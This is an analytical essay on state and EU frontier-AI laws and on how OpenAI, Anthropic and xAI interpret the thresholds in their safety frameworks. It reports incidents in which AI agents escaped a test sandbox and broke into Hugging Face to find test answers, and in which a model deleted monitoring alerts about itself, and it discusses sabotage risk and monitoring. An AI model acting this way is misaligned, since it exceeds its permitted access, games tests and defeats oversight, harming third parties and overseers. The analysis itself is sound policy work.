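New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, the trade news site The Paypers reported in November 2026. Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million. The shorter deadline matters in an emergency, but a company still has to decide that an event qualifies before reporting it.

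Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and is similar to California's law, but it adds annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require them. Many framework commitments leave records that only the company can see. An auditor could inspect these records, which would make breaches easier to find. But the audits may not expose loopholes, because an auditor who checks only whether a company followed its framework would have to pass a company that followed a weak one.

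The European Union sets a lower compute threshold and much higher fines. Under its AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would be at five times the European threshold but only half of California's. Lawmakers wrote that the total includes computing used to generate artificial training data, which would count part of the computing used for distillation. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the limit would be €300 million.

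The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act. Meta refused to sign it in 2025, but companies that don't sign are still bound by the Act and have to show compliance some other way. A critic should therefore avoid calling the Code a law or concluding that non-signatories have no legal duties.

### One document for the law and another for the company's own policy

OpenAI designates its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under SB 53. The document is also the public summary of a fuller safety and security framework under the EU Code. OpenAI said the document applies "relevant parts" of the approach in its Preparedness Framework to specific legal obligations. The older Preparedness Framework can define catastrophic risk differently and has no compute threshold.

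Anthropic makes a similar separation in a footnote to its Responsible Scaling Policy. It says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for harms such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and addresses the specific thresholds in laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. Elsewhere in the policy, it calls the document voluntary.

California's definition covers much smaller harms than the companies' better-known policies do. Suppose an AI system carries out a cyberattack without human oversight, causing explosions that seriously injure 60 people and do $2 billion in damage. The risk of such an attack would meet California's definition, but the harm would fall far short of the thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that count as severe harm in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It would hardly destabilise global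 systems either. Anyone who read only the better-known policies would wrongly conclude that the companies had no duties concerning this risk.

Companies have good reasons to keep the documents separate. A company that wants to promise more than the law requires may be reluctant to do so in a document where every failure could cost $1 million. Separate documents also let it change its research methods without rewriting a legal filing. But a company can also use the separate document for promises it would rather not have enforced. SB 53 penalises a company that fails to comply with its own "frontier AI framework", and the company can argue that this means only the document it designated.

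A prosecutor could respond that OpenAI says its two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices", and that the legal one refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on how the company governs deployment. SB 53 also bans misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, wherever the company makes them. No court has settled how far these arguments go. A watchdog group has already accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by departing from its published safeguards with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026.

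The legal document needs the same close reading as the voluntary one. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use of its frontier models, "including" the risk that a model gets around oversight. OpenAI applies its processes to the models it has released, but to internal models only "in some cases", and only for the risk that they get around oversight. The law gives that risk as just one example, so OpenAI's wording leaves out other internal risks, such as an employee using an unreleased model to plan a cyberattack.

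OpenAI also describes severe harm as more than 50 "fatalities" or $1 billion in losses, leaving out the serious injuries that count under the law. It introduces these figures with "including", so they may only be examples, and elsewhere it adopts the law's definition of catastrophic risk. The omission looks more like loose drafting than a loophole, but a company under pressure could try to rely on it.

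The framework also makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with SB 53 and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for complying with the EU Code. A reader who has written "OpenAI" in the actor column should replace it with the relevant company before asking who would pay a fine.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI after the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face during internal testing. The cover of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws older than SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and a section of the Civil Code covers public nuisances, meaning conditions that harm or endanger the community. The cover doesn't cite SB 53, although a plaintiff can use a breach of another statute to prove an "unlawful"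 practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

SB 53 would have been an awkward basis for much of the case. If an incident causes no deaths or injuries and less than $1 billion in damage, it counts as a critical safety incident only if the model used deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must also have occurred outside a test designed to elicit it and shown a materially greater catastrophic risk. The older laws more easily fit the Attorney General's main accusations, which are that OpenAI ran dangerous models without adequate safeguards, broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its precautions. He also alleges that OpenAI deliberately removes protections from models during experiments and training. A policy limited to public releases would not apply at those stages.

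The remedies differ too. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reported that the state wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, a ban on the alleged practices, and repayment of money that people and organisations lost. It would take 400 such violations to equal one maximum penalty under SB 53. The court order could matter more than the money. The state is asking a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

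OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. He said that since the break-in, OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from their instructions. His response addresses the charge that OpenAI has been careless and secretive since July more than the charge that its earlier assurances were misleading. A court will have to judge the latter by comparing those assurances with what OpenAI knew and did at the time.

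Private groups are also using the Unfair Competition Law. In November 2026, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) named Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX as defendants. The consumer group Public Citizen is among the other plaintiffs. The plaintiffs could not have sued for penalties under SB 53, because only the Attorney General may seek them. If either case succeeds, a company will gain less by leaving a promise out of its compliance document, because a court could hold it to its other public assurances.

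## Testing whether a threshold can be argued away

Even if a company accepts that its policy covers a model, it can avoid the heavier duties by arguing that the model has not reached a capability threshold. A reader can test for this weakness by first describing a model that would plainly alarm the people who wrote the policy, then searching the threshold's definition for a word that would let the company argue that the model falls below it.

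OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons is a good first exercise. A model meets it by giving "novice" actors, people with a basic relevant technical background, "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats. Suppose a model does little for novices but lets trained microbiologists make a known pathogen in a tenth of the usual time. OpenAI would surely be alarmed, but the model isn't High, because that threshold counts only help to novices. It isn't Critical either, because that threshold requires a dangerous new threat or a model that can do all the laboratory engineering without human help. In practice, a model this useful to experts would probably help novices too, so the gap may never matter. A careful reader would still ask whether OpenAI ran any trials with experts.

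### Quantities, conditions, baselines and proxies

The word "meaningful" is vague. If 8 of 100 novices complete a practice task without the model and 14 of 100 complete it with the model, a cautious company could call the difference meaningful and a hurried one could call it noise. Setting a number before the test leaves much less room for argument. OpenAI does this for its automated tests with "indicative thresholds", which are scores that suggest a model may have reached a capability threshold.

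When a threshold joins its conditions with "and", a company can argue that a model falls short of it by disputing any one of them. If a threshold has five conditions and an alarming model has an independent 80 percent chance of meeting each, the model has only a 33 percent chance of meeting them all (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33).

Requiring multiple conditions can also delay a trigger, as in OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. A model can reach it by causing a "generational" improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (four weeks, for example) and sustaining that pace for several months. If "several" means three, OpenAI would have built about three new generations of models before it could confirm the last condition. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator and offers an earlier alternative, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", but doesn't explain how it would recognise one.

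A threshold that measures a model's help against "existing tools" becomes harder to cross as those tools improve. If 5 percent of novices succeed with ordinary tools, and three successive models raise the figure to 10, 15 and 20 percent, each model adds only five points to what was already available, but together they quadruple the success rate. OpenAI avoids this problem in its biological threshold by comparing every model with the tools available in 2021. Its self-improvement threshold also uses a fixed date, the "2024 baseline" of its researchers, but this is harder to apply because many of those researchers may have left, and their replacements have no 2024 baseline at OpenAI.

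Finally, a threshold may depend on proxies, which are easier or safer tests that stand in for a dangerous task. A high proxy score can work well as a warning if the company responds by assuming the model has the dangerous capability, but a low score is much less reliable as evidence that the model lacks it. OpenAI used proxies in both ways before it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

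Under OpenAI's framework, a model is High in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do so by automating entire operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, meaning systems made fairly difficult to attack, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three proxy tests for this threshold: hacking-contest puzzles, attacks on web applications, and operations in simulated networks. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass OpenAI's cut-offs on all three. OpenAI warned that this didn't prove the model had reached the High threshold, partly because the simulated networks had no defenders who might interrupt an attack. It treated the model as High anyway because it could not rule that out.

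That was a sensible use of proxies, but the margins could be thin. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90 percent on the web application test, which OpenAI uses to measure consistency. Its predecessor, which OpenAI had judged not consistent enough to be High, scored 87 percent. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the two models differed by about three attempts out of 102.

The argument was about what the High rating required. A table in OpenAI's framework lists each threshold with its associated risk and safeguards. For High cybersecurity, the table requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". These safeguards are meant to stop a model from working against OpenAI while the company's staff are using it.

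The disputed words are in the risk column, where OpenAI warns that models able to bypass its internal controls could compromise its ability to manage every other risk, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Elsewhere it defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long sequence of actions sufficient for something like a cyberattack.

OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" its wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when a model combined High cybersecurity capability with long-range autonomy, and that it would make this clearer in future versions. It also acknowledged that if the duty had applied, its monitoring of internal use would have been inadequate, because the monitors reviewed the model's actions only afterwards. The dispute was therefore almost entirely about what the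 table meant.

The Midas Project, the watchdog group that accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, read the safeguards column literally and argued that OpenAI owed the safeguards because the model was High. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the group also said OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. Its spokesperson said that proxy tests and the judgment of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had shown no long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me." *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher's article for the Midas Project, cites the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler as agreeing with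 him.

A lawyer for OpenAI would begin with the heading of the safeguards column, "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines". If each safeguard addresses a risk in the neighbouring column, the misalignment safeguards must address the only risk in that row that involves a model escaping OpenAI's controls. OpenAI describes that risk as arising together with long-range autonomy. The lawyer would argue that requiring protection against a danger the model can't cause would be odd.

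The Midas Project's lawyer would point out that the safeguards column already contains conditions. Misuse safeguards are for "external deployment" and misalignment safeguards are for "large-scale internal deployment". OpenAI evidently knew how to limit a duty there, but it included no condition about autonomy. OpenAI also states elsewhere in the framework that each capability threshold has its own class of safeguards, and long-range autonomy is not part of the High threshold.

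The best evidence for the Midas Project's reading is in an appendix that the disputed instruction refers to. The appendix lists five claims OpenAI could use to show that its misalignment safeguards are sufficient. One is "Lack of Autonomous Capability", supported by tests of long-range autonomy. A company that can show its model lacks autonomy therefore satisfies the duty. If a lack of autonomy meant that the duty never applied, OpenAI would have had little reason to list this claim, since cybersecurity is the only area where its table requires these safeguards at the High level. Lawyers generally prefer a reading that leaves no clause redundant.

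A second table, on abilities OpenAI is still researching, is less decisive. In the row for long-range autonomy, OpenAI calls for a misalignment safeguards report "if a model has High or Critical capabilities in any of the Tracked Categories". Read literally, GPT-5.3-Codex met this condition in two categories, because OpenAI was also treating it as High in biology. But OpenAI headed the column "Potential response", and could argue that the report is due only after long-range autonomy has appeared.

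The wording supports the Midas Project's reading better than OpenAI's. OpenAI's account of what it meant may still be honest, and it fits the purpose of the safeguards reasonably well. In a contract case, a court might resolve any remaining ambiguity against OpenAI because OpenAI chose the words. A safety framework isn't a contract, though, and a court asked to impose a penalty might be more forgiving.

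The two readings also place the burden of proof differently. On the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI had to show that the model lacked autonomy, or that other protections were adequate, before using it widely inside the company. On OpenAI's own reading, it had no such obligation until it found long-range autonomy, and it admitted that it had no robust test for that. It cleared the model using proxies such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of tasks that a model performs by typing commands into a computer.

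Other evidence in the system card was less reassuring. Testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw that the model was still finding new results after tens of hours of analysis. In one simulated network, the model got into the monitoring system and deleted the alerts about its own activity, which is close to the danger described in the risk column. The evaluator Apollo Research found that the model had strong sabotage abilities and warned that gains in such abilities may weaken safety arguments that rely on a model being unable to do harm.

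None of this proves long-range autonomy, which OpenAI defines demandingly: it includes tricking people when an attack requires it. The model also failed every challenge in one outside benchmark of multi-stage cyber operations. But OpenAI rated the model High because it couldn't rule that rating out, and it didn't apply the same standard to long-range autonomy. The two abilities also overlap. A model can qualify as High by automating an entire cyber operation, and OpenAI's own example of long-range autonomy is a cyberattack that no human directs.

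### The Hugging Face break-in and the Critical threshold

A much harder case came five months later, in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet, during an internal test of hacking skills. They then broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test's answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this activity to an internal research model that the company never intended to release. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, played a smaller part. OpenAI had reduced both models' safeguards to measure their full abilities.

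A model reaches the Critical threshold in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that, with suitable tools and "without human intervention", it can find zero-days, which are flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about, and write working exploits for them. These exploits must cover "all severity levels" and work against "many hardened real-world critical systems". The second condition is that it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a high-level goal.

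In the threshold's wording on exploits, "all severity levels" presumably means flaws up to and including the most severe. Read literally, the phrase would exclude a model that could find only the most severe flaws and no minor ones, which OpenAI can hardly have wanted. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, still saw room for dispute. He suggested to Nolan that the threshold might require a more serious class of flaw, such as one that gives an attacker control of the kernel, the core of an operating system. The agents did take full control of at least one machine at Hugging Face. But the kernel flaw they exploited on OpenAI's own machines on 19 July was already public, so it was not a zero-day.

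The word "many" is a bigger obstacle, because the zero-days that OpenAI described were in only two systems, its internal service for distributing software packages and Hugging Face's platform. But the threshold concerns what a model can do, and a break-in shows only what it did in pursuit of one goal. To settle the question, OpenAI would have had to test the research model against other well-defended systems.

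It is also unclear whether these were "critical systems", a term OpenAI doesn't define. A platform for sharing AI models is less obviously critical than a power grid. But the agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, and the risk column lists OpenAI's own infrastructure, alongside military and industrial systems, as a target whose compromise could be catastrophic. Using the risk column to interpret a vague term is easier to justify than using it to add a condition, as OpenAI did in February.

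OpenAI could not easily argue that the targets were not "hardened", because its technical report on the incident concluded that autonomous agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments". The agents did use login credentials that people had accidentally exposed on the internet, which suggests that the defences were imperfect. OpenAI also said that no human had directed the agents' dangerous actions, which satisfies the condition "without human intervention". The evidence on exploits is therefore strong, but it falls short of proof on their number and severity.

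The wording on attacks doesn't include "many" or "all severity levels", so OpenAI would have to rely on "novel" to argue that the threshold wasn't met. But in its first disclosure, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that advanced models can "discover and exploit novel attack paths in real-world systems". Someone defending OpenAI might answer that a new path isn't a new strategy, and could quote the technical report's remark that groups of attacking agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions". However, OpenAI's risk column lists operations with new zero-days as an example of novel operations, and these agents used several new zero-days.

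The condition about a high-level goal is even easier to establish. OpenAI had asked the agents to solve hacking exercises in a closed environment, and nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face. The agents inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers and worked out how to get in on their own, with less guidance than the threshold permits.

A team of cooperating copies should also count towards what a model can do, so the threshold could still apply even though it describes "a model" and many agents carried out the break-in. OpenAI promises in its framework to test models with the best available scaffolds, the software that organises a model's work. The agents in the break-in shared discoveries on an improvised message board, and OpenAI said this gave them abilities well beyond those of any single agent.

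The research model therefore appears to have met the Critical definition through its attack on Hugging Face, even if nobody could show that it had met the wording on exploits. The case that GPT-5.6 Sol met the definition is weaker. Its agents copied some private data and reproduced an exploit that the research model's agents had already worked out, but they did not lead the main attack.

Critics reached much the same view within days. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…*, quoted Calvin saying the internal model looked "awfully like" it had met the Critical criteria. Johnston thought the model would meet them on a plain reading, although he had doubts about severity. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain much better how the threshold worked.

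OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models were Critical. Its spokesperson said that the company was conducting a thorough review and would publish a technical report. On 28 July, OpenAI added that it would take the matter to its Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee under the Preparedness Framework once the review was complete. It was reasonable for OpenAI to wait a few weeks for facts, but the public already knew enough to ask the question, and OpenAI's eventual answer was incomplete.

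OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said the company had assessed previous models, "including GPT‑5.6‑Sol", as High and not Critical. It did not name the research model, and OpenAI's summary of the incident on 26 August gave that model no rating. In September, OpenAI designated Astra as its first Critical model, which implied that it had never rated the research model Critical.

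The label might have made little practical difference to the research model, because OpenAI had stopped running it and locked away its weights by the end of July. But it would have shown outsiders how OpenAI interprets its own words. OpenAI's treatment of Astra offers some clues. On 7 August, OpenAI began treating Astra as possibly Critical because it "cannot rule out" the rating. It is hard to see how OpenAI could have ruled out the same rating for a model that had just broken into another company. When OpenAI explained in September why Astra met the threshold, its main examples from expert testing were attacks on one hardened browser and one hardened operating system. OpenAI may have had further evidence, but these examples suggest that "many" need not mean a large number.

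The break-in also reopened the February dispute. Johnston told Nolan that OpenAI had excused itself then by saying GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, whereas the new models had worked on their own for days. On OpenAI's own reading, a High model with long-range autonomy needed misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI disclosed that it had not been running its monitors of the models' reasoning on these evaluations, and that they would have caught the activity more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

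A hostile reader could still find a loophole. OpenAI reported that only a small number of its staff had used the research model, so it could argue that this wasn't a "large-scale" deployment. It could also argue that a test isn't a deployment at all. But the activity was large when measured by the number of agents and the amount of computing, and OpenAI does not specify in the framework which measure counts.

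### A precise limit on the wrong thing

Numerical thresholds remove some of these arguments, but the number has to measure the danger. xAI used results on the MASK benchmark, with a limit of 50 percent, as an indicator of loss of control, the risk that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. But MASK measures how often a model under pressure to lie contradicts what it otherwise appears to believe, not whether people can control it.

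Gallagher says a model above the limit could not be deployed, while the Future of Life Institute found no specific response attached to the number. A week after publishing the limit, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent. xAI said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher objects that loss of control is arguably a greater risk with such models, because they act on computers instead of only answering questions.

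Grok 4.1 Thinking, a later model, scored 49 percent and passed. A score this close to the limit is weak evidence that the model is under it. On a test of 1,000 questions, the margin of error would be about three percentage points (1.96 × √(0.49 × 0.51 / 1,000) ≈ 0.031), so the model's underlying rate could easily be above 50 percent. A 50 percent limit is also strange because a model could lie in nearly half of these situations and still pass.

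The deeper problem is that lying is different from loss of control. In a lying rate, a lie about a trivial fact counts as much as a lie about sabotage. The rate also doesn't measure whether a model could escape from a sandbox or would try to. The agents that attacked Hugging Face often described what they were doing openly in their reasoning and on their message board. A model could answer every question on MASK honestly and still break into another company's systems to finish a task.

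xAI's limit did have one advantage over OpenAI's more relevant definition. Anyone could see that 71.9 was more than 50, so xAI could not claim that Grok Code Fast 1 had met the limit and had to argue that the limit didn't cover it. OpenAI could leave the research model unrated, and outsiders had no number with which to contradict it.

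## Asking who decides that a threshold has been reached

Anyone could compare xAI's published score with its published limit. Most thresholds are harder to check, because the company designs the tests, runs them, interprets the results and announces whether its own model has crossed the threshold. The company also bears the consequences if it has. OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards, so whoever rates a model Critical may be stopping the company's most important project.

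When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it acknowledged that the old version gave it an incentive not to declare that a higher threshold had been crossed, because doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that this was one of the company's reasons for the change. Banks that calculate their own risk face a similar temptation. In 2012, JPMorgan ended a breach of a risk limit by adopting a new risk model.

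A company can also make an honest mistake about the facts. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in safeguards that Anthropic found itself and disclosed in a later risk report. Anthropic searched the affected chats with a model, which flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards, and staff who read those 62 found no clearly concerning misuse. But Anthropic had to correct its February report, and it concluded that other undiscovered problems of this kind were now more likely.

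### From the test to the signature

A developer exercises discretion long before anyone signs a decision, including when it chooses which test results count as a warning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a model released that February, describes a trial in which biologists with PhDs used the model to write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Graders counted the critical failures in each protocol, out of a possible 18. In earlier rounds, Anthropic had treated an average below 4.5 failures as an important warning sign. After consulting experts, it lowered the figure to 1.8, which it considered a better match for the obstacles people would face in a laboratory.

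The change did not affect the result for Opus 4.6, whose users averaged 6.6 failures. But a future model whose users averaged three failures would have triggered the old warning but not the new one. Users of Opus 4.6 were also given only three days, while users of the previous model, Opus 4.5, were given four and averaged 5.6 failures. Opus 4.6 may therefore have looked less helpful partly because its users had less time.

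The software around a model, called a scaffold, can matter just as much. In one test, Opus 4.6 had to make a piece of low-level code run faster. Anthropic had set the mark at a 300-fold speedup, which it equated with 40 hours of expert work. With an experimental scaffold, the model passed that mark by reaching a 427-fold speedup. This was more than double its result with the standard scaffold, so the standard result must have been below 214-fold and short of the mark.

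Anthropic also used Opus 4.6 to debug the software for its own evaluations, under time pressure. The company saw no significant risk in this case but warned that a misaligned model could influence the tests meant to measure it.

Someone then has to interpret the results. At Anthropic, the testing teams wrote a report, and a separate internal team criticised it before it went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group receives a report on the automated tests. It can find that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper research. The scores alone don't settle this finding, because OpenAI also relies on "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

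Judgment is unavoidable, since a fixed score can be wrong in either direction, but a company could use judgment only to explain away high scores. A rule that a threshold counts as crossed when there is doubt would limit this. OpenAI comes close to such a rule in its Frontier Governance Framework, where it writes that "out of an abundance of caution we have treated models as crossing" a threshold when it could not rule that out. This describes what OpenAI has done in the past, so it could stop without breaking a promise.

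### Who can overrule whom

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who prepares or reviews the assessment | The Safety Advisory Group, which leadership appoints | Internal experts, with comments from other staff |
| Who makes the final decision | The chief executive or a person the chief executive designates | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who settles doubts about the policy | The Safety Advisory Group, on whether it covers a model | The Responsible Scaling Officer |
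| What the board can do | Review a decision and reverse it | Receive the decision and the report after approval |

OpenAI's leadership appoints the members and chair of the group that advises it, and members serve for one year unless leadership reappoints them. OpenAI says this balances continuity with fresh perspectives. It also means that leadership could remove a member who keeps delaying launches within a year by letting their term end, without having to dismiss them.

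OpenAI's framework doesn't make clear who decides that a model has crossed a threshold. In one passage, the advisers "determine" whether it has and then recommend what to do. In another, leadership makes "all final decisions". A cautious chief executive could accept the advisers' finding and decide only whether the safeguards were good enough, but one in a hurry could cite the second passage to reject the finding as well.

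At Anthropic, the two officials make the "ultimate determination" about whether a risk assessment is adequate and what the company may deploy. The policy doesn't explain what happens if they disagree. They then "promptly" inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. But both must approve beforehand if the case depends heavily on the risks competitors already pose. The Trust is the most independent body in the process. It elects a majority of Anthropic's board, and its trustees may not directly hold the company's stock, Fortune reported in October 2026.

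OpenAI's framework lets its board reverse a decision. Anthropic's policy has no such clause, although a board can normally overrule or replace a chief executive. OpenAI doesn't promise to tell its board before a release, though, and a release is difficult to reverse once millions of people are using the model.

Anthropic gives its employees more ways to check its decisions. It must give at least 200 of them an unredacted copy of each risk report, and staff can report suspected breaches anonymously. It also commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year. That review covers procedure, so a badly mistaken finding could pass if the required people had signed it.

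### The decision on Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's policy at the time included a threshold called AI R&D-4, for models that could do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. A model that crossed it needed a level of security that Anthropic already had. The company also had to write a case that identified the main risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals and explained how it had reduced them to acceptable levels.

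Opus 4.6 scored too high on most of Anthropic's automated tests for the company to use them to rule this threshold out, so it relied mainly on a survey of sixteen technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether, with three months of work on the surrounding software and tools, the model would have a better than even chance of being able to replace an entry-level researcher. Eleven people thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it.

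Anthropic then contacted the five who had given the more worrying answers. It reported that they had either had an easier or different threshold in mind or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It gave the final result as 0 out of 16. It had not decided in advance how many positive answers would be too many.

Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but called the case for this "more tenuous than for any previous model" and the margin "unclear". It also wrote on 10 February that ruling out the threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Since October 2024, its policy had required a positive argument that a model was "sufficiently far" from each threshold, which is hard to make without knowing the size of the margin.

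Anthropic's best defence is that it did the extra work anyway. When it launched Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model with greater capabilities, so that compliance would not depend on such difficult judgments. It published the *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 on 10 February, shortly after releasing the model. The report defines sabotage as a model using its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely.

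Anthropic put the risk at "very low but not negligible". It argued that its training methods were unlikely to produce a model with consistently dangerous goals, that tests had found no such goals in Opus 4.6, and that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide them. It also argued that even if the model tried to cause harm, it would struggle to succeed under the company's monitoring because it had limited ability to reason secretly and carry out long plans. METR read the unredacted report, and its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence generally clear, though METR wanted more analysis in places.

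The disputed finding therefore made little difference to the safeguards for this model. The promise could still become a loophole, however. The system card applies it to frontier models "exceeding" Opus 4.5, while Anthropic's policy page applies it to those "clearly exceeding" Opus 4.5. Deciding whether a model "clearly" exceeds Opus 4.5 requires some of the judgment that the promise was meant to avoid.

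### What outsiders made of the survey

Later in February, Anthropic used the same survey in its first general risk report. In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. But METR judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish this, and wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only that evidence.

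METR's most damaging criticism was that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all sixteen people had put the chance at 40 percent, they would all have chosen that answer, and Anthropic could still have reported a result of zero. METR suggested adding an option for below 1 percent or letting people enter their own figure.

The follow-up could also push the result in only one direction. If some of the five had misread the question, some of the other eleven may have too, but nobody asked them to reconsider. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. METR also learned that one of the five had never directly said that the model fell short. Only fifteen of the sixteen participants had given that answer, so "none of the participants" was inaccurate, and METR expected Anthropic to correct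 it.

The wording may also have influenced people. The survey included a statement that it was one of the main inputs on ruling the threshold in or out, and the crucial question appeared under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR doubted that staff could judge such things accurately in any case, because its earlier experiments had found that developers were poor judges of how much AI affected their work. It also objected that AI could dramatically speed up research without fully replacing any researcher.

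METR relied partly on its own tests of the model. It also noted that the public had been using Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. That is good evidence that Anthropic reached the right answer, but it wasn't available on the day of release. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reached a similar verdict in *Claude Opus 4.6* within days of the launch, arguing that releasing the model was correct but that Anthropic's process "is breaking down" and would not reliably give the right answer for a stronger model.

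### When Anthropic must accept outside review

METR's review was optional. Anthropic's current policy requires such a review only if a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version is "significantly redacted".

| | Anthropic has not concluded that the model is highly capable | Anthropic has concluded that the model is highly capable |
|---|---|---|
| Public report not significantly redacted | Review optional | Review optional |
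| Public report significantly redacted | Review optional | Review compulsory, by at least one outside reviewer |

Under Anthropic's policy, a model is highly capable if "we conclude", meaning Anthropic concludes, that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. That threshold is much higher than AI R&D-4, which Anthropic dropped in version 3.0. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of automated research.

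In Anthropic's example of doubling, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, for a combined gain of ninefold. Progress at double that rate would fit two years into one, for a gain of 81-fold (9 × 9).

In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that the threshold is crossed only if the overall pace rises. Suppose a shortage of chips would have cut the yearly gain from ninefold to threefold, but AI models doing research kept it at ninefold. The models would have doubled the pace people could have managed alone, but they would not have crossed the threshold. Anthropic explained that it wants to detect runaway acceleration, and that a steady pace might just continue. Models could therefore be doing a large share of the company's research before the first condition for outside review applies.

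The second condition is better drafted. A report counts as significantly redacted if it leaves out so much important information that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully assess the conclusions. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board and the Trust can each make that finding, so none of them can block it alone. The policy doesn't give the board or the Trust the same right to find that a model is highly capable.

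Requiring both conditions makes some sense, because outsiders can review a nearly complete public report without Anthropic's help, and there are few qualified reviewers to assign to weaker models. The problem is the lower left cell of the table, where Anthropic has concluded that the model is below the threshold but may have redacted the evidence that would let anyone check. That conclusion removes Anthropic's duty to find an outside reviewer, even though it is the one that most needs outside review.

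In April 2026, Anthropic partly closed this gap by letting the Trust request an outside review of all or part of any risk report. A request makes the review compulsory, whichever cell of the table applies. But the review may be "public or private", and the policy doesn't specify who chooses. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not used this power for the August risk report, and thinks it should next time.

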